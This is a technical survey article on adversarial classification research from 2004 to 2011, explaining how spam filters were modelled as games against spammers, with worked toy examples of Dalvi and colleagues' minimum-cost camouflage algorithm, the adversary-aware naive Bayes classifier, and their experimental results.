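# Adversarial classification and adversarial learning as formal problems, 2004–2011

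## Spam filters, linear classifiers and two-player games

Adversarial classification is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers when some or all of their inputs come from people who want them to fail. A classifier here is a function that assigns each input to one of two classes, malicious (or "positive") and innocent (or "negative"). Each input, or instance, is a list of feature values. For an email, these values might record which words occur in the message. Between 2004 and 2011, a small group of computer scientists formulated the contest between spammers and spam filters as a mathematical problem. Email was a convenient test case because data were plentiful and spammers were real opponents. The researchers also had in mind network intrusion, credit card fraud and web search, where site owners change their pages and links to rank higher.

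### The assumption that spam breaks

A learning algorithm takes a training set of instances with their correct labels and searches a family of candidate functions for the one with the smallest total error on that set. This procedure makes sense only if later data resemble the training data. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) call this assumption stationarity, meaning that future data points follow the same distribution as the training set. Under this assumption, predicting future data well reduces to fitting past data.

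Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, describe how spam senders design message templates to score low on current filters, then use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to fill them in and send them out. Card fraudsters similarly adjust how much they charge per day, or the types of business they charge from, to avoid setting off alerts. Formally, the training data come from one distribution, p, and the later data from another, ṗ, which the opponent shaped with the classifier in mind. A low error on a sample from p then guarantees very little about the error on ṗ.

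Researchers had already built learners that cope with concept drift, the name for data that change over time. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) gives a spam example in which a word such as "hurricane" may be highly predictive in the training set but absent from later mail. That change comes from the news and would happen whatever filter the provider was running. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that such learners allow the source of the data to change with time, but not as a function of the classifier itself. Retraining on fresh mail corrects for ordinary drift, but it also gives a spammer a new filter to study, and so helps to bring about the next change.

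Dalvi and colleagues also tested the effect of ordinary drift alone. They trained filters on mail from a linguistics mailing list and tested them on a different collection, where they performed only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection. This was a mild test, since the legitimate mail in the second collection consisted of conference and job announcements, which are presumably fairly similar to the traffic of an academic list. Their simulated spammer, by contrast, did heavy damage to a standard filter in every setting they tried. *On the Vulnerability of Classifiers to Exploratory Attacks* (2018) uses "drift" more loosely, for any divergence between training and test data, and counts attacks on a deployed classifier as one cause among others. Even under this broader definition, such attacks still depend on the classifier.

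### How a filter adds up words

According to Dalvi and colleagues, the de facto standard spam filter of 2004 was naive Bayes. Training it consists of counting. For each word, the program works out what fraction of the spam in the training set contains the word, and what fraction of the legitimate mail does. To judge a new message it combines these fractions by Bayes' rule, under the "naive" assumption that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. The odds that the message is spam are then a product of one ratio per feature, multiplied by the overall ratio of spam to legitimate mail. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

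log [P(spam | message) / P(legit | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(word i | spam) / P(word i | legit)]

Each term in the sum is the log-odds weight of one word. A word that occurs in 1% of spam and 7.4% of legitimate mail has a weight of ln(1/7.4), or about −2.0. A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail has a weight of +2.3, and a word equally common in both has a weight of zero. The absence of a word also has a weight, so adding the word changes the score by the difference between the two weights, but this correction is small for uncommon words. The filter classifies the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold.

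The independence assumption is false of real language, where words like "thesis" and "supervisor" tend to appear together, but the filters worked well anyway. The assumption also helps attackers. Because the score is a sum of separate terms for each word, "thesis" lowers it by the same amount in a student's note and in an advertisement for pills. A spammer can therefore keep all the incriminating words in a pitch and outweigh them with innocent ones.

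Other popular filters have the same weakness because they also rely on a weighted sum of word features. A maximum entropy filter, which is equivalent to logistic regression when there are two classes and yes-or-no features, sets the odds of spam equal to exp(Σ λᵢXᵢ), where Xᵢ is 1 if word i is present and λᵢ is its weight. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a weighted sum. Lowd and Meek explain in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that maximum entropy differs from naive Bayes in how it is trained. Naive Bayes models the joint probability of the features and the label, whereas maximum entropy chooses the weights that make the correct labels most probable given the messages. A linear support vector machine, also widely used to classify text, fits the boundary between the classes directly, as maximum entropy does.

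All three are linear classifiers under the definition that Lowd and Meek (2005) use for their proofs in *Adversarial Learning*. A linear classifier consists of a vector of weights w and a threshold T, and it labels an instance x malicious if w·x > T. The distance |w·x − T|, called the gap of the instance, is the amount of weight that an attacker would have to add or remove to change its label. An attack that relies only on the weights and threshold therefore applies in principle to any of the three, but the number of words it needs can differ because different training methods give the same word different weights.

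Where the threshold should lie depends on the price of the two possible errors, and in email the prices are very unequal. A delivered spam costs its reader a moment and the provider some storage, while a legitimate message lost in the spam folder may be a job offer or an order from a customer. Dalvi and colleagues gave their filter a utility of 1 for each correct decision and −1 for each spam delivered, and then tried −10, −100 and −1000 for each legitimate email blocked. A filter that maximises expected utility should call a message spam only if

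P(spam | message) / P(legit | message) > [U(deliver legit) − U(block legit)] / [U(block spam) − U(deliver spam)]

With their numbers, the right-hand side is 5.5, 50.5 or 500.5, so the log-odds threshold is 1.7, 3.9 or 6.2. A spam message with log odds of 7.0 is 5.3 above the lowest threshold but only 0.8 above the highest. When a provider is more careful not to block legitimate mail, the spammer therefore has to disguise the message less.

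### A toy filter

An invented filter with four useful words is small enough to work through by hand. One spam message, an advertisement, scores 3.0 above the threshold. The spammer can add any of the following good words, meaning words whose presence makes the filter more inclined to call a message legitimate:

| Good word | Weight | Times more common in legitimate mail than in spam |
|---|---|---|
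| thesis | −2.0 | 7.4 |
| meeting | −1.2 | 3.3 |
| lab | −1.1 | 3.0 |
| regards | −0.9 | 2.5 |

No single added word gets the advertisement past the filter. Adding "thesis" leaves the score 1.0 above the threshold, and adding "regards" as well leaves it 0.1 above, so the message is still blocked. "Thesis" with "lab" puts the score 0.1 below the threshold, and "thesis" with "meeting" puts it 0.2 below, so either pair gets the message delivered. Without "thesis", the spammer needs all three other words, whose weights total −3.2. Repeating a word has no effect because this filter records only whether a word is present.

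Such a change, which makes an already trained classifier label a malicious instance as innocent, is called an evasion. The spammer's best evasion depends on his cost function, which assigns each possible change a number for the effort or lost sales it causes him. If every added word has the same cost, the two pairs are equally good and the three-word version is worse. The provider cannot simply set the four weights to zero, because they help keep real mail from students and colleagues out of the spam folder.

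### Queries and games

So far the spammer has known the filter's weights. Real spammers seldom do, but they can experiment. In a membership query, the attacker submits an instance of his choice and sees only the label the classifier gives it. Suppose the spammer opens an account with the provider and mails himself the advertisement with "thesis" and "regards" added, and it lands in the spam folder. He swaps "regards" for "lab", and the message reaches the inbox. He now knows, without having seen a weight or a score, that "lab" makes the message look more legitimate to this filter than "regards" does. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) assume that an attacker can submit anything he likes, as often as he likes, but acknowledge that this does not always hold in practice.

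In game theory, a player's best response is the move that serves him best given the other player's move. Suppose every added word costs the spammer the same, and a sale is worth more than the cost of adding two words. His best response to the toy filter is then to add "thesis" and either "lab" or "meeting". If the provider removes only "thesis" from the filter, the best response is to add "meeting", "lab" and "regards" if a sale is worth the cost of adding three words, and otherwise to add nothing.

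The remaining notions differ in what each player expects of the other and in who moves first. A second invented example illustrates them all. A provider can run the automatic filter alone or also pay people to review messages that score close to the threshold. The spammer can send plain advertisements or pad them with good words.

| | Spammer sends plain advertisements | Spammer pads with good words |
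|---|---|---|
| Automatic filter only | provider loses 1, spammer gains 0 | provider loses 4, spammer gains 3 |
| Filter and human review | provider loses 2, spammer gains 0 | provider loses 5, spammer loses 1 |

Padding pushes many messages close to the threshold, and reviewing them all costs the provider more than letting them through. The spammer loses 1 in the last cell because he paid for padding that did not work.

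**Minimax** means choosing the move whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The provider can lose at most 4 with the automatic filter alone and at most 5 with human review, so a minimax provider runs the filter alone. This rule is right for a zero-sum game, in which the opponent gains exactly what the player loses. Brückner and Scheffer object that it is often too pessimistic for spam and fraud, where the opponent wants money, not damage for its own sake. In the table, minimax rules out human review because of an outcome that a profit-seeking spammer would avoid.

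A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone. In this game, it is the automatic filter against padding. A provider who added review would lose 5 instead of 4, and a spammer who stopped padding would gain nothing instead of 3. No other cell is an equilibrium. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, argue that an opponent has good reason to play such an equilibrium only if it is the only one and both sides move at the same time, know each other's options, gains and losses, and pursue their own interests. Some games have no equilibrium of this simple kind, and others have several.

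In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a move and the follower sees it before responding. If the provider leads with the automatic filter, the spammer pads and the provider loses 4. If the provider leads with review, padding no longer benefits the spammer, who sends plain advertisements, and the provider loses 2. Moving first therefore helps the provider if the commitment is credible. Once the plain advertisements arrive, the provider could reduce the loss by 1 by dismissing the reviewers, and a spammer who expects this will pad after all.

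### The papers in order

Dalvi and colleagues published the first formal model in 2004. They asked how a classifier should label instances when its opponent will disguise each malicious one optimally. They assumed that both players fully know each other's costs and that the attacker also knows the classifier's weights.

Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier. In 2005 they asked whether an attacker limited to membership queries, which show only how the classifier labels a chosen example, could still find a way to evade it with small changes, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. Their good-word paper addressed the more practical question of how many words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam past two types of working filter.

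In 2006, Globerson and Roweis asked how to train a classifier to perform as well as possible when an opponent can delete a limited number of features from each instance, always choosing the most damaging ones. In "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?", published the same year, Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks into types, including some that corrupt the training data, a possibility that Dalvi and colleagues had excluded by assumption.

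In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) asked when a game between a learner and an opponent with partly different interests has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Christian Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof of their main theorem, and the three published a revised version in 2012.

In 2010 Nelson and colleagues asked whether the 2005 result on queries extends beyond linear classifiers to any classifier for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A longer account, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), followed in July. The same year, in *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues asked how to evaluate whether a learning system is secure, and used the spam filter SpamBayes as their worked example.

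In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer used a Stackelberg game to study which filter a learner should choose when it must commit to one before the spammer responds. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, expanded an invited talk the same year into an overview of what they called an emerging field. They asked, among other things, what limits an adversary's capabilities in a particular application.

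## How the 2004 game defines the attacker and finds the cheapest disguise

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues define, a defender builds a classifier and an attacker then disguises malicious instances to get them past it. Innocent and malicious instances come from two fixed distributions. The defender learns a function C from a training set that the attacker has not touched. The attacker chooses a plan A, which replaces each malicious instance x with A(x) before it reaches the classifier. If he leaves an instance unchanged, A(x) = x. He cannot alter innocent instances, so a spammer can disguise his own advertisements but cannot tamper with other people's mail to make the filter block it.

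### Gains and costs

The defender receives a utility UC(label, true class) for each instance, normally positive for a correct label and negative for a mistake. The defender also pays a cost Vᵢ for measuring feature i, and may leave expensive features unmeasured. Checking whether a word occurs in an email costs next to nothing, so the spam experiments left this part of the model untested. In counter-terrorism, one of the other applications the paper considers, measuring a feature can require many staff and expensive equipment. The defender wants a classifier that maximises

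Σ P(x, y) · [UC(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vᵢ]

where the outer sum runs over all instances x and classes y, and the inner sum over the features that the classifier measures.

The attacker's expected utility has the same form:

Σ P(x, y) · [UA(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here UA is positive when the classifier misses a malicious instance and zero for all innocent instances. When the classifier catches a malicious instance, UA is negative in the theory and zero in the experiments. The attacker's choice depends only on ΔUA, the difference in UA between a malicious instance being missed and being caught, which is set to 20 in the experiments. W(x, x′) is the attacker cost function, the total cost of changing x into x′. It is the sum of a cost Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) for each feature, which is zero if the feature is unchanged.

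The game is not zero-sum. In the experiments, a delivered spam message gives the attacker a utility of 20 and the defender a utility of −1. The defender also loses utility by blocking legitimate mail, which doesn't affect the attacker, and gains nothing from the utility the attacker loses by editing messages.

### What the players know

Dalvi and colleagues make two assumptions about knowledge before they work out the attacker's move. The first is that both players have complete information. Each knows all of both players' costs and utilities, as well as the naive Bayes model, including which features it uses and the probability of each feature value in each class. The researchers concede that this is unlikely in practice, but consider it plausible that each player can roughly guess the other's parameters.

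The second assumption is that the attacker believes the defender is unaware of him, so he plans against the ordinary naive Bayes filter. This makes his task much simpler, because if he expected the defender to adapt, his best disguise would depend on the defender's reply, which would depend in turn on the disguise. Instead, he faces an ordinary optimisation problem against a filter he takes to be fixed. He can solve it separately for each message, because altering one message does not change how the filter treats another.

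### The cheapest disguise as an integer program

The attacker can ignore any feature that the classifier does not measure. For the rest, he starts from the gap, which in this paper has a sign:

gap(x) = log odds that x is malicious − log threshold

The filter blocks message x if the gap is positive. Otherwise, the message already gets through and the attacker does nothing.

Suppose the gap is positive. Changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′ replaces one log-odds weight in the sum with another, and the attacker's progress, ΔLO, is the old weight minus the new one. Because naive Bayes adds the weights, the progress from several changes also adds up, so the attacker needs a set of changes whose total ΔLO is at least the gap.

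To find the cheapest such set, Dalvi and colleagues give every possible change a variable δ, equal to 1 if the attacker makes the change and 0 if he does not. The attacker then solves:

minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) · δ(i, xᵢ′)

subject to Σ ΔLO(i, xᵢ′) · δ(i, xᵢ′) ≥ gap(x), with at most one new value for each feature.

This is an integer linear program, meaning that the objective and the constraints are weighted sums and the variables must be whole numbers. Its solution is the minimum cost camouflage of x, or MCC(x), the cheapest altered version of x that the filter calls innocent. The attacker then compares its cost with what he would gain:

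A(x) = MCC(x) if the filter blocks x and W(x, MCC(x)) < ΔUA; otherwise A(x) = x

If the cheapest disguise costs more than a delivered message is worth, the attacker sends the original and lets the filter catch it. He never disguises a message only partly, because that would cost him something without getting it past the filter. He also never disguises it more than necessary, because he knows the filter's exact threshold.

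For the advertisement in the toy filter, the gap is 3.0 and the four good words offer progress of 2.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9. Suppose each added word costs one unit, as in the simplest of the paper's scenarios. The program becomes:

minimise thesis + meeting + lab + regards

subject to 2.0·thesis + 1.2·meeting + 1.1·lab + 0.9·regards ≥ 3.0

where each word stands for a variable that is 0 or 1. The solutions are the two pairs already found, "thesis" with either "meeting" or "lab", at a cost of 2. With a payoff of 20, the spammer adds two words. With a payoff of 1.5, he would send the advertisement unaltered.

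When all words cost the same, the attacker does not need the full program. He can add the most innocent words first until the message gets through, because no other set of the same size brings it closer to passing. Dalvi and colleagues use this shortcut in their scenario with unit costs. They describe it as adding words in decreasing order of log odds, but the order has to be increasing for the most innocent words to come first. They also say that a payoff of 20 allows 20 additions, but their rule requires the cost to be strictly below the payoff, so the attacker can add at most 19.

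Their second scenario charges by length, as if the spammer paid for every bit he transmitted. Each added character costs 0.1, which changes the answer for the toy filter:

| Added words | Progress | Characters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| thesis, meeting | 3.2 | 13 | 1.3 |
| thesis, lab | 3.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| meeting, lab, regards | 3.2 | 17 | 1.7 |

Ranking words by strength or by progress per character doesn't reliably find the lowest-cost disguise, because the attacker has to add whole words and the best combination depends on the size of the gap. Taking the strongest words first selects "thesis" and "meeting" at a cost of 1.3, when "thesis" and "lab" would do for 0.9. Ranking by progress per character puts "lab" first and "thesis" second, which gives the right answer here. But if another advertisement had a gap of only 1.9, "thesis" alone would close it at a cost of 0.6, while this ranking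 would add "lab" first and still need "thesis", for a total cost of 0.9.

### Why the problem is hard, and how FindMCC solves it

Dalvi and colleagues point out that the integer program is NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved an NP-hard problem in polynomial time would yield polynomial-time algorithms for a very large class of problems, including many for which nobody has found one. They base the claim on the 0-1 knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit.

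"Adversarial Classification" does not spell out the reduction from the knapsack problem, but it is short. Suppose the traveller's items weigh 10 kg in total and the knapsack holds 7 kg. The traveller must leave behind at least 3 kg and wants those items to be worth as little as possible. If each item becomes a good word whose progress equals the item's weight and whose cost equals the item's value, and the gap is set to 3, then the words in the cheapest disguise correspond to the items the traveller should leave behind. Any method that quickly solved every disguise problem would therefore quickly solve every knapsack problem.

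The difficulty of the knapsack problem gives a spam filter little protection, because the problem is hard only when its numbers need many digits, and an attacker can round the log odds. Once he has turned them into whole numbers, for instance by counting in tenths, he can use dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller versions of it and storing each answer for reuse.

The paper's algorithm, FindMCC(i, w), returns the lowest cost of reducing the score by w using only the first i features, together with the list of changes. If w is zero or less, the cost is 0. If w is positive and no features are left, the reduction is impossible and the cost is infinite. Otherwise, the algorithm tries each value that feature i could take, including its present one, and skips values that would make the message look more malicious. For each of the rest, it adds the cost of the change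 to the cost of achieving the rest of the reduction with the first i − 1 features, and it keeps the lowest total.

For the toy filter with a price per character, count progress in tenths and take the words in the order "regards", "lab", "meeting", "thesis". The attacker calls FindMCC(4, 30), and the algorithm compares two options for "thesis":

- Without "thesis", the other three words have to supply 30 tenths. They can do so only together, at a cost of 1.7.
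- With "thesis", which costs 0.6, the other three words have to supply 10 tenths. "Meeting" would do this for 0.7 and "lab" for 0.3, while "regards" supplies only 9 tenths and falls short. The cheapest total is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

The second option is cheaper, so the algorithm returns "thesis" and "lab".

The running time is at most proportional to the rounded gap times the total number of values that all the features can take. With four yes-or-no words, this is 30 × 8 = 240 steps, more than checking all 16 combinations would take. With 1,000 candidate words, it is 60,000 steps, against 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The paper calls this running time pseudo-linear. It grows linearly with both the number of features and the size of the rounded gap, so rounding ten times more finely takes ten times as long.

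Coarse rounding can produce a disguise that fails. If the attacker rounds everything to the nearest whole number, "thesis" counts as 2 and "regards" as 1, so together they seem to close the gap of 3. But their true total is 2.9, so the filter still blocks the message. The attacker can avoid this by rounding progress down and the gap up, though he may then use more words than he needs. Finer rounding brings the result as close to the true optimum as he likes.

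Two pruning rules save further work. The first identifies messages that are not worth disguising. It finds the change that makes the most progress per unit of cost and multiplies that rate by the attacker's whole payoff. If the result is smaller than the gap he has to close, no disguise is worth its cost and he can skip the search. In the toy filter with a price per character, the best rate is that of "lab", 1.1/0.3, or about 3.7 per unit. With a payoff of 0.8, he could make at most 2.9 of progress, which is not enough, so he sends the advertisement unaltered. With a payoff of 0.85, the limit rises to 3.1 and the rule does not apply. He has to run the algorithm to learn that the cheapest disguise costs 0.9, which is more than his payoff.

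The second rule helps when features can take many values but there are only a few different costs. If several new values for the same feature cost the same, the attacker needs to consider only the one that makes the most progress. He can then go through all the changes at a given cost from strongest to weakest and stop once their total progress covers the gap. The inequalities printed for this last step appear to be reversed, but the idea is clearly that a weaker change is never necessary if he can swap it for an unused stronger one at the same cost. When each word costs one unit, the rule keeps only "thesis" and "meeting", which immediately solves the toy problem.

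Dalvi and colleagues state that this pruning never affects the optimal solution. That is true when features record only whether a word is present, because each feature can then change in only one way. The claim can fail when a feature can change in several ways at different costs, because the stronger change may be to a feature that the attacker has already altered at a lower cost. None of the paper's three scenarios has such features.

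### Why the paper does not solve for a Nash equilibrium

The attacker's move is a best response to one particular classifier. In a Nash equilibrium, the classifier would also be a best response to the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues give an existence result only for a special case, in which the attacker either can change x into x′ for exactly one unit or cannot make the change at all. Their Theorem 2.1 states that this game always has a Nash equilibrium, which an algorithm can find in time polynomial in the number of instances. They omit the proof for lack of space.

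The theorem has limited practical use. It does not cover the toy filter, where adding two words costs more than adding one. The number of instances doubles with every yes-or-no feature, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of instances takes time exponential in the number of features. Both players would also need to know the exact probability of every possible message.

Finding an equilibrium is much harder in the general case. Four yes-or-no words give 2⁴ = 16 different messages. A classifier can label each message in two ways, so the defender has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 classifiers to choose from. If the attacker could turn any message into any other, he would have 16¹⁶ plans, or about 18 billion billion. With ten words, the number of classifiers already has 309 digits. The number of strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features, and the best algorithms known in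 2004 for finding Nash equilibria in general games took time exponential in the number of strategies in the worst case, which makes the total triply exponential. Dalvi and colleagues also considered correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal recommends a move to each player and neither gains by ignoring it. These can be found in time polynomial in the number of strategies, which is still doubly exponential in the number of features.

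Their other objection is that an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which they call highly unrealistic in this setting. If the opponent plays differently, standard game theory gives no guidance. This objection is in some tension with the rest of the paper, where the attacker computes an exact optimum and the defender relies on his doing so. But this attacker needs less sophistication than an equilibrium player, because he only has to optimise against a filter he already knows, without working out how a rational defender would respond. The paper leaves open whether equilibria exist in the general game and what form they take. Instead of solving for one, it has the players move in turn, starting with a classifier trained as if nobody were tampering with the data.

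Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, object that computing only best responses lets each player adapt just once. They give an efficient algorithm that finds all the Nash equilibria of a related game, in which the defender must choose at random among classifiers. Out of the enormous number of possible classifiers, the defender needs only a small family, each of which applies a threshold to the reward an attack would bring. But their attacker picks any attack from a finite list, with no original message to preserve. He collects the attack's reward even if the defender detects him, and incurs a fixed penalty for detection. The result therefore does not settle the question for the 2004 game, where the cost of an attack depends on the message the attacker starts from.

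### Which parts of the attacker are modelling choices

An attacker who weighs evasion against its cost became the standard model. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) reports that earlier work had modelled evasion this way "almost universally". The 2004 attacker also has several more specific properties.

The game assumes that the attacker's costs add up feature by feature. FindMCC depends on this, because it records only how much of the gap remains, not which words the attacker has already added. Additive costs are reasonable if he thinks of and inserts each word separately, but less so if he pastes in a whole newspaper paragraph, where the hundredth word takes almost no extra effort. The model also counts the cost of the disguise for every message, although a spammer who sends a million messages from one template creates the disguise only once.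 Later formal work mostly kept additive costs. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* gives each feature its own cost per unit of change, which may be zero if the attacker does not care about the feature or infinite if he must preserve it.

The modeler must also choose the size of the costs, and a recent study of phishing websites shows that this choice can matter a great deal. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) computed the lowest-cost evasion for phishing sites described by 30 features, again with additive costs. They used uniform-cost search, which examines altered versions of a site in order of increasing cost until it finds one the classifier accepts. Unlike FindMCC, this method does not need a classifier that adds up weights, so they could also apply it to three kinds of tree-based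 model.

The researchers assigned a cost of one or two units to changes that take hours or days, such as editing links or installing a free security certificate, and four or eight to changes that take weeks, such as building up traffic. The median cost of evasion was 2 for all four classifiers. When they doubled the cost of the quick changes for one of the tree-based models, its median doubled to 4, but the attacker still changed the same three features most often. In a test with only eight features, they did not allow the attacker to make slow-changing features look fully legitimate. Between 17% and 19% of the phishing sites then could not evade the tree-based models within the budget, but every site could still evade the linear one. The minimum cost of evasion is therefore hard to interpret without the list of costs used to calculate it, and the researchers based these costs on their own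 estimates of how long each change takes. Conclusions about which features are more vulnerable than others may be safer, at least when costs change in proportion.

The 2004 attacker also knows exactly which features the filter measures, and this list stays the same throughout the game. As future work, Dalvi and colleagues suggest letting people add features in each round. A spammer's cheapest disguise for the old list might then stop working.

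Finally, every delivered message earns the attacker the same payoff. This may be acceptable for bulk advertising, but Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, point out that a fraudulent transfer of $2,000 can be worth far more to a criminal than one of $200. Their attacker goes ahead only if the gain from an attack exceeds its cost by a chosen margin, so he is willing to spend more to disguise the larger transfer. They found that defences which treat all attacks as equally important can make a classifier less robust against such an attacker. In their main experiments, they still assume that the cost of a disguise is the sum of the costs of its individual changes, and that disguising an example does not change its value. The second assumption is questionable for fraud, where a criminal may evade detection by asking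 for less money, but the results changed little when they dropped it.

The defender may not know the attacker's payoffs and costs, even if fixed values describe them well. *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2019) keeps the structure of the 2004 game but replaces the known payoffs and costs with probability distributions that express the defender's uncertainty. The defender draws many possible attackers from these distributions, finds the best attack for each, and counts how often each attack is best. If the defender knew the attacker's payoffs and beliefs exactly, every draw would give the same attack, and the model would again have the single predictable attacker of the 2004 game.

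## How the 2004 classifier anticipates the attacker, and what happens in repeated play

In the 2004 game, the spammer plans his disguise against an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and the defender then replaces that filter with an adversary-aware one that expects the disguise. Dalvi and colleagues derive the replacement by further assuming that the spammer carries out his optimal plan exactly and that changing a feature in two steps never costs him less than changing it directly.

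### From the disguised message back to the original

The filter receives a message x′, which may be an original or a disguise. Of the quantities in Bayes' rule, the spammer's tampering alters only one. The overall share of spam stays the same, and so does the probability of x′ among legitimate messages, because he cannot touch those. What changes is the probability that a spam message arrives looking like x′. Since the defender knows the spammer's plan A, the new probability is a sum over all the originals that A turns into x′:

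P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), over all x with A(x) = x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered, either because the ordinary filter lets it through or because no disguise is worth its cost.

The defender then chooses the label with the higher expected utility, using P_A(x′|+) where the ordinary filter uses P(x′|+):

U(+|x′) = P(+) · P_A(x′|+) · UC(+,+) + P(−) · P(x′|−) · UC(+,−)

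U(−|x′) = P(+) · P_A(x′|+) · UC(−,+) + P(−) · P(x′|−) · UC(−,−)

In each UC, the first sign is the label the filter assigns and the second is the true class. The first line of the paper's Algorithm 3 ends with UC(−,+), the small penalty for delivering spam. It should end with UC(+,−), the large penalty for blocking legitimate mail. The error appears to be only in the printed algorithm, because in the experiments the filter missed more spam as the penalty for blocking legitimate mail rose, as it should with the correct term.

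In the toy filter with a price per character, suppose that "thesis" occurs in 1% of undisguised spam and "lab" in 2%. The advertisement arrives with both words in it, 0.1 below the ordinary threshold. Four originals could have led to it:

| Original | Spammer's move | Frequency relative to x′ in undisguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement with both words | sends it unaltered | 1 |
| Advertisement with "thesis" | adds "lab" | 49 |
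| Advertisement with "lab" | adds "thesis" | 99 |
| Plain advertisement | adds both | 4,851 |

The frequencies add up to 5,000, so P_A(x′|+) is 5,000 times P(x′|+). This raises the log odds by 8.5, and the message now scores 8.4 above the threshold. A student's note that contains the same two words and scores 4.0 below the threshold keeps its score, because it would be 0.9 below even without them and no spammer would have needed to add them. The defender can therefore catch the padded advertisement without penalizing every message that contains "thesis" and "lab".

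### Narrowing down the originals

The list of word combinations that the spammer might have added is short when there are two suspicious words, but it has more than a billion entries when there are 30. The defender would have to solve the spammer's optimisation problem for each entry. Dalvi and colleagues prove several results that reduce this work.

Their Lemma 5.1 uses the fact that an optimal spammer makes no superfluous changes. If he did alter a feature, undoing that one change must put the message back above the threshold:

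gap(x′) + LO(original value) − LO(present value) > 0

where LO is the log-odds weight of a feature value. Consider the advertisement with "thesis", "meeting" and "regards" added, which scores 1.1 below the threshold. Without "thesis" it would be 0.9 above, and without "meeting" 0.1 above, so the spammer may have added either word. Without "regards" it would still be 0.2 below, so an optimal spammer did not add that one.

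Theorem 5.2 concerns messages that already contain part of a disguise. If the lowest-cost disguise for the plain advertisement is to add "thesis" and "lab", then the lowest-cost disguise for an advertisement that already contains "thesis" is to add "lab". If the second advertisement had a lower-cost disguise, the spammer could add "thesis" to the plain one and then apply that disguise, for a total cost below the supposed minimum. This proof relies on the assumption about the cost of changing a feature in two steps.

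The theorem lets the defender begin with originals that differ from x′ in a single feature. If the spammer would not turn such an original into x′, the defender can also rule out every original that differs from x′ in that feature and others. In the example with three added words, this rules out both remaining originals, so no optimal spammer would have produced the message from any other. Without "thesis", the message needs a reduction of 0.9, and the cheapest way to get it is to add "lab". Without "meeting", it needs a reduction of 0.1, and "lab" is again the cheapest word to add.

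Several changes may survive these checks, and their combinations can still be too numerous to examine one by one. Theorem 5.4 therefore bounds the sum over altered originals. The lower bound counts only the originals that differ from x′ by one surviving change, all of which do lead to x′. The upper bound counts every combination of surviving changes, whether or not the spammer would have made it. Because naive Bayes treats features as independent, the upper bound is a product:

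P(x′|+) · [Π (1 + rᵢ) − 1]

Here rᵢ is the probability of x′ with feature i changed back to its earlier value, divided by the probability of x′ itself. If the feature could have had several earlier values, rᵢ is the sum of these ratios. The printed formula seems to be missing the factor P(x′|+). Without it, the terms are ratios, and their sum is not a probability.

For the advertisement with "thesis" and "lab", the lower bound is 49 + 99 = 148 times P(x′|+), and the upper bound is 50 × 100 − 1 = 4,999 times, which is also the exact value here. If the lower bound is enough to justify blocking the message, the defender can block it without calculating further. If even the upper bound is too small, the defender can deliver it. In the toy example, the lower bound plus x′ itself raises the score by 5.0, which is more than enough to block the message. Dalvi and colleagues found that the lower bound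 alone worked well in their experiments.

### Experiments on two mail collections

The first collection, Ling-Spam, has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. The second, Email-Data, has 642 legitimate messages (370 about conferences and 272 about jobs) and 789 spam messages. For ten-fold cross-validation, Dalvi and colleagues split each collection into ten parts and used each part in turn to test a filter trained on the other nine.

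They simulated three kinds of spammer. The spammer's cost depends on the number of words added in Add Words and the number of characters added in Add Length. In Synonym, the spammer cannot add anything but can replace a word with a synonym from the lexical database WordNet, at a cost of one unit. The filter in this scenario also counts how often a word occurs. The spammer's payoff is 20 in all three scenarios.

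The table gives the errors on Ling-Spam for each of the three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, with the number of spam messages delivered before the stroke and the number of legitimate messages blocked after it:

| Filter and mail | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, untouched mail | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Naive Bayes, Add Words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
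| Adversary-aware, Add Words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, Add Length | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, Add Length | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, Synonym | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, Synonym | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

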